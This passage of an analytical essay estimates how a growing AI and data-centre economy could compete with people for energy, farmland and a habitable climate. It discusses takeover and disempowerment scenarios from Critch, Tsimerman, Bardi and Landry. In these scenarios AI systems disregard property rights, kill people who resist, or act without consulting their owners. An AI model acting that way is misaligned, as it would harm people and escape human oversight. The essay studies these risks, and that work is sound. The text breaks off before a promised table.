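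A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 10 cents. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh from existing plants, this falls to 8.3 cents because the same cost is spread over more sales. If the grid must spend another $500 million a year on new plants and lines to serve the data centre, it rises to 12.5 cents. Regulators can prevent that increase by charging the data centre for the new equipment. According to TechRadar, the IEA has found no consistent link so far between data centres and higher prices, but it warns that households could pay more where all customers share the cost of expansion.

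Conflicts over water have also been local. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the municipal supply in 2021. The city went to court to keep a newspaper from publishing the figures and gave up after more than a year.

A survey cited by Breakthrough Journal found that US voters now worry about farmland as much as water or electricity costs. The journal also cites a Washington Post analysis which found that a third of the country's largest data centres stand on former farmland. Developers look for flat, open land with good access to water, which also suits crops, and they can outbid farmers for it. *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* (Roepel, 2026) describes offers of about $60,000 an acre, around ten times the average price of US cropland. Some farmers in Pennsylvania and Kentucky have refused.

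Amazon plans to build a $4 billion campus of nine buildings on 472 acres of cornfield in Wilmington, Ohio. Fifteen neighbours sued the city, and the case moved to federal court in May 2026, according to WCPO's *'We don’t want to live here anymore'*. Their lawyers object that officials signed secrecy agreements and knew of the plan almost a year before the public did.

Other communities have temporarily banned new data centres, including three cities in south-eastern Virginia in the summer of 2026, according to WVTF's *As farmers face mounting financial pressures, advocates want to keep farmland away* (2026). But a ban may only send a project elsewhere, as a farmer argues about a blocked $6.3 billion project in Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land*. The article mentions bans in about 500 jurisdictions.

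Data centres threaten the food supply much less than the local anger suggests. Ohio lost a million acres of farmland between 2004 and 2024, mostly to housing, industry and solar plants, and the Amazon site covers about one two-thousandth of that area. Breakthrough Journal, whose publisher favours technological answers to environmental problems, points out that US farm output has more than doubled since 1948 while cropland and pasture shrank by about a fifth. Its case is convincing at today's scale, but it depends on data centres continuing to use relatively little land.

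Humans direct all of this demand. Companies build data centres because customers pay for the computing, so these disputes show which resources humans and machines both use, but not how an AI in charge of its own industry would behave. At present, a farmer can also turn down an offer because the law protects the farmer's title to the land, and a city council can ban construction. An indifferent AI that had become more powerful than any government would not have to respect the farmer's title or the council's ban.

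### Machine power compared with food

Human food and machine electricity are both flows of energy, so they can share a unit. A year has 8,760 hours, and 485 TWh spread evenly over them comes to

485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in energy at an average rate of 116 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. For the world's 8.2 billion people, that makes

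8.2 billion × 116 watts ≈ 950 GW

People therefore take in about 17 times as much energy as food as all the world's data centres use as electricity.

The difference is even larger if the human side includes all the plant growth that people take, which Matej and colleagues put at 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon for 2020. Plant matter containing a tonne of carbon holds roughly 37 billion joules, so the total averages about 14,000 GW over the year, some 250 times the data centres' electricity use. The machines' total is also incomplete, because power stations that burn fuel lose much of its energy as heat, and mines and chip factories use energy too.

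The energy in human food is unlikely to remain greater than data-centre consumption for long. The difference is 17-fold, but if data-centre consumption kept growing as fast as the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030, about 15.6 percent a year, it would double every five years and exceed the energy in food around 2045. The IEA does not forecast growth at that rate for so long.

### Why the demand for food levels off

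Appetite limits how much a person eats. Even if everyone ate 3,000 kilocalories a day, well above what most people need, food would supply 145 watts per person. Population also seems likely to stop growing. In 2024 the United Nations projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly decline. At 3,000 kilocalories a day each, 10.3 billion people would consume about 1,500 GW of food energy, less than 60 percent more than people consume today.

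The land needed to feed them could grow by more than that, because a person who has eaten enough can still switch from beans to beef, and cattle eat many more calories of plants than they provide as meat. Better crop yields reduce the land needed. Both effects depend on what people eat and how they farm, and the amount each person can eat limits both.

Nothing similar limits the demand for computing. An AI could use more computers to run more copies of its software, simulate its plans in finer detail or check its work again. Whether it had reason to would depend on its goals, but it would never feel full. In the model of two competitors, an AI with this kind of demand corresponds to a rival with a very high carrying capacity.

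Human demand for things other than food hasn't levelled off either. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, report that world energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024. Energy use therefore rose 3.6-fold, while the population grew about 2.5-fold. People who have eaten enough still buy cars, larger houses and flights. Open-ended demand is a human trait too, and the comparison with machines favours humans only on food.

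Machines can also multiply faster than people. The human population has never grown much faster than 2 percent a year, because children take many years to grow up. Factories can produce a server in months, and AI companies have increased their stock of machines by tens of percent a year when they had the money.

### Growth of 3 percent against 15 percent a year

Nachtrieb, of the MIT Sloan School, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, calculated how soon continued growth would use up the energy available. They assume that demand grows by a constant proportion:

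D(t) = D₀e^(rt)

D₀ is demand today, r is the yearly growth rate, and t is the number of years from now. If a source can supply at most L each year, demand reaches that ceiling when

t = ln(L/D₀)/r

The logarithm, ln, grows slowly, so a much larger source adds little time. At 15 percent growth a year, a source a thousand times larger lasts only 46 years longer. The growth rate, r, has a much stronger effect, because multiplying it by five divides the time by five.

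Nachtrieb and Smith start from the world's total energy use, which they put at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20,000 GW. They compare annual growth of 3 percent, close to the recent rate for electricity, with 15 percent, their estimate for AI. Demand doubles every 23 years at 3 percent and every four and a half years at 15 percent.

The first two columns of figures in the table follow from their formulas. The last column is a recalculation in which only data centres' energy use grows, starting from 485 TWh in 2025.

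| Ceiling | Years at 3%, all energy use | Years at 15%, all energy use | Years at 15%, data centres only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 303 | 61 | 100 |
| Waste heat that would bring the surface to 100 °C | 333 | 67 | 106 |
| All deuterium in the oceans | 680 | 147 | 186 |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,020 | 204 | 243 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could fuel fusion power plants. It is a stock rather than a yearly flow, so Nachtrieb and Smith add up consumption over time to find when it runs out. Catching the Sun's entire output would take a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, but that would allow only 143 more years of growth at 15 percent a year.

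The 61 and 67 years come from an unrealistic starting point. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the AI growth rate to all of the world's energy use, but data centres account for only about a quarter of one percent of it. Starting from data centres alone adds 39 years to each figure, so steady growth at this rate would still reach the limits of the planet in about a century.

Their computer simulation avoids the problem by letting AI grow at 15 percent and everything else at 2 percent. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out around 2200, close to the date in the last column. They also estimate that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but the growth rates in their simulation put that closer to 2056.

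The 15 percent growth rate is reasonable for data centres as a whole. Nachtrieb and Smith derive it from the last five years of data. Down To Earth gives 12 percent for the same period, and the IEA recorded 17 percent in 2025. But the 1.5 percent of world electricity that Nachtrieb and Smith attribute to AI matches the IEA's figure for all data centres. AI started from a smaller base and has lately grown much faster.

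The calculation's main assumption is that the growth rate stays constant, but nothing in the calculation supports this. No industry has kept up such growth for a century. The model also leaves out materials, pollution and farming. The result is most useful for showing what would have to happen to prevent crowding. Unless growth slows greatly at some point, no energy supply on Earth is large enough to leave room for both machines and people.

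### What could stop the growth

An AI might have a goal that needs only limited computing. If its task were to keep one factory running, it would have no obvious use for a planet's worth of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even such goals could lead to unlimited growth. An AI that had to make a million paperclips could never be certain it had counted them correctly, so it might keep building equipment to check.

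That argument works only if growth has almost no drawbacks for the AI. Suppose that each doubling of its computers halves its chance of having miscounted, starting from 1 percent. The first doubling lowers the chance by half a percentage point, and the tenth by only a thousandth of a point. Even a small drawback, such as wear on its machines or a risk of conflict, would then outweigh the gain. An AI with a limited goal would probably stop growing early if its designers gave it some reason to use fewer resources.

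This protection is weaker if there are several AIs with different goals. AIs that stop growing leave energy and land to those that keep growing, which own nearly all the machines after enough doublings. Limited goals would reliably protect people only if every powerful AI had them, or if the AIs that had them restrained the others.

Greater efficiency is less likely to limit demand. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now.

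Yet total consumption rose, because

change in energy use = change in number of tasks × change in energy per task

AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2024. If energy per task fell to a tenth, they did the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. Part of that increase came from tasks that use more energy, since generating a video or completing a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

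People also use more computing when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Efficiency reduces an AI's pressure on humans only if the AI has a fixed amount of work to do. An AI with open-ended goals would use the energy it saved for more computing.

Shortages are the strongest brake at present. The IEA report in the Régie de l'énergie's file describes long waits for almost everything a data centre needs:

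- Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines about five.
- A connection to the grid can take five to ten years.
- Makers of the fast memory that AI chips use can supply at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to open.

Money and public consent are also limited. The IEA estimated that meeting its projection would require $3.9 trillion in investment from 2026 to 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. Nachtrieb and Smith add that rising electricity prices could make AI less profitable, and that developers may run out of high-quality human text to train on by 2032.

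Most of these obstacles come from the way the human economy works. An AI with its own industry would not need investors or planning permission, and it could build its own turbines and power lines. It would still have to mine metal and build factories before it could expand, which would limit how fast it could grow. The IEA expects the physical shortages to ease after 2030.

Shortages of this kind slow growth but do not limit its final size. If data centres' energy consumption kept growing at 3 percent a year instead of 15, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 500 years instead of 100. People would have four more centuries to secure their share of land and power.

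## Solar panels against crops: which land machines would want

The more land a growing machine economy needs for each unit of power, the sooner it would push people off their fields. Sunlight is the Earth's largest renewable source of energy, and crops and solar panels both need open land to collect it. Panels produce far more usable energy than crops do from the same area.

### Power from a square metre

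The world's farms cover 48 million square kilometres and feed 8.2 billion people, which works out at about 0.58 hectares, or 5,800 square metres, per person. Each person takes in food energy at an average rate of 116 watts, so farmland yields

116 watts ÷ 5,800 square metres = 0.02 watts per square metre

Much of this land is thin pasture. Counting only the 15.7 million square kilometres of cropland raises the figure to about 0.06 watts, which is a slight overestimate because some food comes from grazing animals.

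Individual crops provide much more food energy per square metre than the average for all cropland. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021) calculated average yields of nine staples from FAO harvest records in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*. A square metre of maize provides 2,640 kilocalories a year, or 0.35 watts. The cropland average is lower mainly because farmers also grow animal feed, fuel and fibre, and livestock burn off most of the energy in their feed. People also throw away some of their food.

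In the same study, Leger and colleagues used data from over 600 large sites and found that a typical solar farm converts only 4.1 to 5.6 percent of the sunlight falling on the whole site into electricity. By their formula, that gives 5 to 10 watts per square metre, depending on how sunny the place is. A new panel converts nearly 20 percent under test conditions, but a farm has gaps between its rows and also loses power to heat, dirt and electrical equipment.

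Other estimates are similar. *Spatial energy density of large-scale electricity generation from power sources worldwide* (Nøland, Auxepaules and colleagues, 2022) cites a typical value of about 10 watts. *The potential land requirements and related land use change emissions* (Van de Ven, Capellan-Peréz and colleagues, 2021) projects how much land solar power would occupy by 2050, assuming better panels than today's. The projected areas imply 4 to 5 watts in the European Union and 12 to 16 in India. A range of 5 to 15 watts covers most places, and the calculations below use 8.

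The table converts these figures, and Nøland and colleagues' figures for other power sources, to the same unit.

| Use of the land | Average yield (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Food, all farmland | 0.02 |
| Food, cropland only | 0.06 |
| Plants burned to make electricity | about 0.1 |
| Wheat | 0.18 |
| Maize | 0.35 |
| Sugar beet | 0.60 |
| Wind farm on land | 2 |
| Solar farm | 5–15 |
| Gas power stations, with their wells and pipelines | 175–375 |

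Machines can therefore get 250 to 750 times as much power from a hectare of solar panels as people get from an average hectare of farmland. The ratio falls to about 80 to 250 for cropland alone and about 15 to 40 for a field of maize. Food and electricity are not interchangeable, so the ratios compare the power that people and machines each get, in the form they use, from the same area of land.

An AI with solar panels would want land for the panels and have little use for crops as fuel, because panels yield about a hundred times as much electricity as burning plants grown on the same land. It could use much less land by burning gas, but only while the gas lasted.

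### How little land each machine needs

Data centres used electricity at an average rate of 55 GW in 2025. At 8 watts per square metre, solar panels could supply that from about 7,000 square kilometres. The world's farmland covers nearly 7,000 times that area, but the food people get from it contains only 17 times as much energy as the data centres use.

A machine that draws one kilowatt needs 125 square metres of panels, about a fiftieth of the farmland that feeds one person. In the model of two competitors, the competition coefficient a₁₂ for such machines is therefore about 0.02, if farmland limits the human population and the panels stand on that farmland.

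People could also use panels to get more food from less land. Leger and colleagues analysed a process that uses solar electricity to make hydrogen, methanol or formate (a simple carbon compound). Bacteria feed on one of these, and people harvest the bacteria for protein. At best, the process turns 0.4 percent of the sunlight into human food. In a sunny place, that is about 0.8 watts per square metre, more than twice the yield of maize. About 1.2 million square kilometres, a fortieth of today's farmland, could in principle supply as many calories as people now eat.

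That is a theoretical limit. People can't live on protein alone, the growth rates were measured in laboratories, and the calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the production plants. The process would use about 1,400 watts of electricity per person, so feeding everyone this way would take more than three times the electricity the world uses now. People would need less land but would compete with machines for panels and power.

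Machines could also become more numerous if each one needed less land. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) warns that extreme resource efficiency could cause an extreme rebound in an economy's resource use, as in the Jevons paradox.

### Why machines could outbid farmers

Solar panels' high energy yields also make each hectare more valuable to machines than to a farmer. Suppose a hectare of panels produces 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 8 watts per square metre. If each kilowatt-hour sells for one cent more than it costs to produce, excluding land, the hectare earns $7,000. An average hectare of maize yields 5.8 tonnes. If maize sells for $200 a tonne and growing it costs $900 a hectare, the farmer has about $260 left. The panel owner could pay more than 25 times as much rent.

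The ratio of rents is different from the ratio of yields, because panels cost far more than seed. It would also change as panels replaced crops, because food would become scarcer and more expensive until farmers could pay $7,000 too. People would then pay that rent through the price of their food. At about 0.19 hectares of cropland per person, that would be about $1,300 a year each. Many people in rich countries could pay that, but it is more than the whole income of someone who lives on three dollars a day.

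*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same process in general terms. If AI systems can use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than humans, there will be economic pressure to move those resources away from human uses. Basic goods could become unaffordable even as the economy produces more. High food prices normally protect farmland by making farming profitable, but this protection fails when hungry people have no money to spend.

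### Starvation without an attack

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman describe a future in which this process continues until nearly everyone dies, although nobody set out to kill them. They present this future as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast.

In their scenario, robots gain legal rights and start working independently from 2030. They soon do almost every job better than people, and they become the main buyers of goods as well as the main producers. Only a small fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots, and robot voters outnumber human ones. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment becomes more profitable than farming it. Food runs short, and pollution that does not affect machines rises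 in some places. Some people try to take back control by force, and the machines kill them. Most of the rest starve or die of other side effects within a few years of the end of farming.

*The Limits to AIs* (Bardi, 2026) draws on Gause's experiment to describe a similar danger. Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who wrote the essay with the AI model Claude, argues that AIs would compete with humans for land by covering it with solar panels, and would not need to fight them. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole Earth and no living thing could survive.

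Neither essay calculates how much power the machines would have to use. At 8 watts per square metre, panels on all of today's cropland would produce about 126,000 GW, more than six times the world's current total energy use. A robot economy might eventually need that much, but only after it had grown enormous.

Famine could begin much earlier in poor regions, though farming would move elsewhere before it disappeared. Van de Ven and colleagues found that when solar farms displace crops, farmers elsewhere clear new land. For every 100 hectares of solar farms in the European Union, people would clear 31 to 43 hectares of unmanaged forest worldwide. Wild animals would therefore lose land well before people ran out of food.

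The least convincing part of the scenario is land ownership. People own or control nearly all farmland today, and they would receive the high rents that machines paid. A farmer could also refuse to sell and keep growing food for the family. For mass starvation to occur, most people would have to have neither land nor income, or the machines would have to stop respecting property rights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers the second possibility, that a sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights and take over all physical capital if human and AI economies came into conflict over energy, land or minerals.

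### Where machines could go instead

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* exempts only an AI economy that operates entirely in space from this danger. Similar reasoning applies to many places on Earth, because machines can work without the mild temperatures, fresh water and soil that people need. They could operate underground, in deserts or in polar regions instead of on farmland. They could also operate on the seabed, where Microsoft ran a sealed container of 864 servers off Scotland from 2018 to 2020.

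Moving computers into caves or onto the seabed would free little land, because computers take up little space compared with the solar panels that power them, and the panels have to stay in sunlight. It would free much land only if the computers ran on another source of energy, such as nuclear power or the Earth's heat.

Deserts have space and sunlight. The Sahara covers about 9.2 million square kilometres, so panels across all of it would produce about 74,000 GW at the same 8 watts per square metre. Nøland and colleagues put the world's energy use in 2020 at 160,318 TWh, an average of 18,300 GW. The Sahara could supply about four times that much. The panels for today's data centres would cover less than a thousandth of the Sahara.

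Bardi compares the likely outcome to the treeline on a mountain. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude trees can't grow and grass survives. Solar panels work best in dry, sunny places where few people have ever lived. They work less well in rainforests, in monsoon regions and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people, though he gives no source.

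Bardi expects most machines to leave for space eventually. A panel near the Earth's orbit receives 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He thinks panels in space would have a ten- to fifteen-fold advantage in practice. Machines there would still have to get rid of their heat, protect their circuits from radiation and find metals. He suggests they would keep mining the Earth, and that the people who remained might have to live with much less metal and simpler technology. The human population is smaller even in his hopeful outcome.

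A plan for industry in space already exists, though it was meant to help humans. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016) proposes sending robots to mine the Moon and nearby asteroids, which contain the raw materials for a complete chain of factories. The robots would build more robots until they needed nothing from Earth. In Metzger's model, landing 42 tons of equipment on the Moon over a few decades could produce an industry of up to 100,000 tons. Landing only 12 tons produces 150 tons, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Metzger calls the model simplistic. He expects the work to take two to four decades.

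Deserts could probably meet demand for 40 years. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at the 15.6 percent a year that the IEA expects up to 2030, the solar panels powering them would cover about 2.3 million square kilometres after that time, a quarter of the Sahara. An AI that built its own factories might grow faster.

### Why machines might take farmland anyway

Machines probably wouldn't prefer deserts for their solar panels, though the case for deserts assumes they would. In *Solar PV Power Potential is Greatest Over Croplands*, Adeh, Good and colleagues (2019) modelled how sunlight, air temperature, wind and humidity affect a panel's output. They checked the model against a solar farm in Oregon and then applied it worldwide. Cropland ranked first of 17 land types for solar potential, followed by grassland and wetland, and barren land ranked fifth. Panels lose efficiency when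 they get hot, so they do best in bright, mild and slightly windy places, which also suit crops.

The ranking doesn't show how much the land types differ, and barren land still did well. Some of the most efficient regions on the map, such as the Middle East, are largely dry. The study's figure for cropland, 28 watts per square metre, is also higher than any real solar farm's average because it ignores the gaps between rows.

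Leger and colleagues' formula supports this too, because solar farms in the sunniest places convert a smaller share of the light. A site with two and a half times as much sunlight as another produces only about 40 percent more electricity per square metre. Van de Ven and colleagues find a larger advantage for sunny countries. In their study, India needs about a third as much land as the European Union for the same output, but much of India's sunniest land is also farmland.

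Human developers already build solar farms on farmland for practical reasons. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that deserts often lack roads, water and power lines. Their model, which assigns land to the most profitable use, puts only about 12 percent of India's solar output in deserts and dry scrub. If solar power supplied about three-quarters of the electricity in Japan and South Korea, solar farms would cover an area equal to 29 to 39 percent of the cropland there. *Ecologically informed solar enables a sustainable energy transition in US croplands* gives similar reasons why American developers don't build only on abandoned and degraded land, even though there is more than enough of it.

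These reasons would matter less to an AI with its own industry. It could build its own roads and put its computers next to the panels in the desert, so it would have far less need for long power lines. It might well start in the Sahara to avoid conflict with people, who rarely defend empty desert the way they defend their farms.

Where it starts matters less if it keeps growing. The most that machines would pay for a farm is

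highest bid = surplus on the farm − surplus on the best free land elsewhere

In the earlier example, panels on a hectare of farmland earned $7,000 a year. If a hectare of free desert earns $6,000, nobody will pay more than $1,000 a year to put panels on the farm instead. That limit stays low while good desert remains, then rises towards $7,000 as the desert fills up and the best remaining free land earns less. For an AI that takes land by force, the same difference limits how much trouble it would accept to get the farm.

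The wilderness that humans barely use covers 47 million square kilometres, almost exactly as much as the world's farms. If the machines' demand for land grew by 15 percent a year, they would take six decades to cover the wilderness. They would cover the farmland within another five years, because their demand would double in that time.

The treeline comparison also fails here, because trees can't survive above the treeline, whereas solar panels still work under clouds. Bardi himself accepts that machines could cover regions with less sunlight, at lower efficiency. The European Union's 4 watts per square metre is low for a solar farm, but it is still about 70 times what the world's cropland yields as food. Poor sunlight would make a region one of the last to be covered, but it wouldn't rule the region out.

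Agrivoltaics, the practice of growing crops beneath and between solar panels, could let people and machines share a field. Adeh and colleagues report that researchers have grown tomatoes and pasture grass this way, and that some kinds of lettuce yield more in the shade than in full sun. They calculate that panels over less than 1 percent of farmland could meet the world's demand for electricity. But the crops need the light that comes through gaps between the panels, and an AI maximizing the power from each hectare would close those gaps.

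Space could be a more lasting alternative. Machines would leave farmland alone as long as an additional watt of power cost less in orbit than on a farm, including the cost of dealing with the people who live there. Metzger's self-copying factories could make orbital power that cheap after a few decades. Until then, a new machine industry would need the mines, factories and roads on Earth, and much of the land around them is already under crops.

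## Changes to air, water and temperature that machines could tolerate

Machines that kept off farmland would still share the air, rivers and climate with people. A computer in the Sahara gives off heat, and a mine in an empty desert can leak metals into groundwater that people drink far away. This is by-product harm, which comes from changing the surroundings without intending to harm anyone or having any use for what is destroyed.

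In the 1980s, electronics makers washed circuit boards with CFC-113, a chlorofluorocarbon that dissolved grease without damaging the parts. Its vapour damaged the ozone layer, a side effect that brought the makers no benefit. Governments phased out the solvent under the Montreal Protocol to protect human health. An AI that made its own circuit boards might find CFC-113 just as useful. Extra ultraviolet light would age the AI's plastics but wouldn't give it skin cancer. Self-interest does little to restrain human polluters, but it wouldn't restrain an indifferent AI at all where the damage hurt only living things.

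### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch described by-product harm on a global scale in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), four years before he co-wrote the scenario in which solar panels replace farms. He imagines companies that buy software to help their managers and soon replace the managers with it. Automated firms close deals faster, so their rivals have to automate too. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other and with robot-run factories. Eventually they can operate without anything from outside the group, which Critch calls a production web.

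People don't object at first, because goods are cheap and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, because the firms pay each other in digital currencies that leave no useful records. By the time people understand the danger, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them, so the firms no longer need to please anybody. The machines don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, so these gradually run out, and people can't survive without them.

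Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of falling behind, and countries with loose rules attract the firms. In the fastest version, self-copying factories start to cover the Earth in the second year. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version, and shutting down one company would only make room for another.

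A government could interrupt this process by making firms pay for the damage they cause. If dumping waste saves a firm $1 million a year and costs people $5 million, a $5 million tax makes dumping unprofitable, whether or not the firm cares about people. But somebody has to measure the damage and collect the money. In one of Critch's versions, governments could stop the firms only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them, so the tax would have to be in place before the firms grew that strong.

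Powerful firms could also agree to limit the damage. A few giant companies could bargain with each other fairly easily, and a handful of governments control most of the world's wealth and weapons. Yet an agreement would protect only what its parties value. Machines would have good reason to limit dust that ruins chips, but no reason to bargain over drinking water unless some of them were working for people.

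Much therefore depends on whether each firm's AI does what the firm's owners want. An AI that does could warn the owners that the water was becoming undrinkable and help them stop the other firms. But the production web could still form if company boards, afraid of falling behind, let their automated managers act without consulting them.

Competition might also be gentler than in the story. Suppose most firms reinvest 99 percent of their income, while a careful firm reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on keeping people safe. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the careful firm's share of the economy falls by only about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold. This is more reassuring about wealth than about pollution, because one careless firm can poison a river even if a hundred others protect it. A later reviewer of Critch's essay similarly objects that large companies can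 stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can resist changes they dislike.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) has since put the chance of human extinction through a gradual process like this at 50 percent. He thinks the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050, and he expects pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three to kill them. He also thinks that 1 to 10 percent of people would knowingly let it happen. These are personal judgements, for which he offers no calculation. He proposes protecting industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare and farming, so that businesses with money and influence keep a stake in human survival.

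A reader of Critch's healthtech essay objected that technology advanced enough to cause these changes would probably kill everyone sooner, through deliberate use or an accident. That seems right for a world at war. But an indifferent AI that met no resistance would have no reason to attack, so slow damage would matter more.

### Landry's argument from worn-out parts

Critch blames competition between firms. The systems theorist Forrest Landry reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that machines wear out. Remmelt Ellen, in *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, explains Landry's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

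1. Every part has a limited life, so a self-sufficient machine economy, one that can mine, build, power and repair itself without human labour, must keep making new parts.
2. The parts and their software vary, and they have side effects on the factories and the environment around them.
3. Variants whose side effects happen to help their own upkeep and copying become more common.
4. Artificial parts need different conditions from living bodies, so these side effects gradually make the planet unfit for people.
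5. No control system can correct all the side effects, and the variants that escape correction are the ones that spread.

Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cats. A cat then eats the rat and becomes the parasite's next host. The parasite redirects the rat's behaviour even though the rat is far more capable.

Landry estimates that the process would kill off ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that it would be this fast because machines can copy software almost instantly, build new hardware in days to months and start from parts that already work. Those reasons support a faster pace than biological evolution, but not the specific figure of 500 years. In *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Will Petillo (2024) summarises the theory as concluding that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can be compatible with life and that the only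 safe course is never to build one.

A critic replied to Ellen that an AI could run many copies of itself that check each other and shut down any that have changed. If ten independent checks each miss one error in a hundred, an error gets past all of them once in 10²⁰ times. Ellen answered that these methods work on simple faults, such as a flipped bit in a file, but can't be extended to the effects that automated factories have on one another.

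That answer is fair about causes, but an AI that wanted to protect people wouldn't have to trace every cause. It could monitor the air, the water and people's health, and close factories when any of them got worse. Ellen objects that temperature and pressure are only two of innumerable conditions that matter. Monitoring people's health would reveal many of the others, though perhaps too late to prevent harm from a poison that builds up slowly.

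The critic also suggested that an AI which understood the danger could move its industry to another planet or shut itself down. This works only if all the machines leave or shut down, since any left running on Earth would keep multiplying.

Landry's argument about the limits of control isn't needed to explain how an indifferent AI could harm people, because such an AI would not try to protect them. The more important claim in this case is that machines' needs would push the planet toward conditions deadly to humans. Ellen supports this claim by pointing out that hardware can withstand a wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies can, but that doesn't show that machines need conditions humans can't survive.

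### What people, crops and electronics can withstand

The table gives approximate limits. They vary with the person, the crop variety and the design of the machine.

| Condition | People | Crops | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Several hours in fully humid air at 35 °C can kill a healthy adult | Maize yields fall above about 30 °C | Most chips work at up to 85–100 °C but wear out faster |
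| Humidity | Damp air stops sweat from cooling the body | Dry air slows growth, and damp air spreads fungus | Damp corrodes metal, and very dry air allows static charge to build up |
| Toxins | Mercury, lead, carbon monoxide and many others | Ozone, salt, heavy metals, weedkillers | Sulphur gases and salt corrode contacts, but most poisons do nothing |
| Oxygen (21 percent of normal air) | Most people lose consciousness below about 10 percent | Roots die without it | None needed, and oxygen slowly corrodes metal |

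Machines made with special materials can tolerate much more heat. Experimental silicon carbide chips have run for about three weeks at 460 °C, the surface temperature of Venus. People would have to live indoors at far lower temperatures, and crops would fail before the heat became too much for people to survive.

Ordinary machines nevertheless do best in conditions that suit people fairly well. Data-centre operators usually cool their servers with air at 18 to 27 °C, because hot chips waste power and fail sooner. Chip factories need purer air and water than people do. Making chips also requires melting silicon, at 1,414 °C, but furnaces can do this without heating the surrounding area.

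Selection would probably favour a cool, dry, clean outdoor climate with less oxygen than now, if it favoured any. Enclosing the machines would usually take fewer resources than changing the planet, so damage to the air and climate is more likely to come from waste than from machines needing an environment hostile to people. An indifferent AI might ruin conditions for people even if it slightly preferred the old ones, as long as the change did little harm to its machines.

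### How waste heat would warm the Earth

Nearly all the energy that anyone uses turns into heat in the end, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it to space. This waste heat sets a limit that cleverer engineering can delay but not remove. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from the rule that the heat entering a planet's surface must equal the heat leaving it. Their equation for the warming can be written as

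ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the average surface temperature without the waste heat, 288 kelvin or 15 °C. Q is the waste heat, and F is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The exponent is one quarter because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface needs to be only a quarter of a percent hotter to radiate 1 percent more heat.

The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect some of it, and the Earth absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts or so, which is 120,000 terawatts (TW; one terawatt is 1,000 GW). Some popular calculations assume the Earth absorbs all the sunlight it intercepts, which puts 1 percent of absorbed sunlight at 1,700 TW instead of 1,200 TW.

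Waste heat of 1,200 TW would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C if nothing else changed. In practice warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. Spread over the whole planet, 1,200 TW is 2.4 watts per square metre, so the warming would be

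2.4 ÷ 3.9 × 3 °C ≈ 2 °C

People now use about 20 TW, which adds only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Energy use would reach 1,200 TW in about 140 years if it grew 3 percent a year, or in about 30 years if it grew 15 percent a year.

The next table applies Balbi and Lingam's equation to that level and to three larger amounts of warming they discuss. The years come from the growth formula used earlier for energy demand, with data centres starting from 55 GW.

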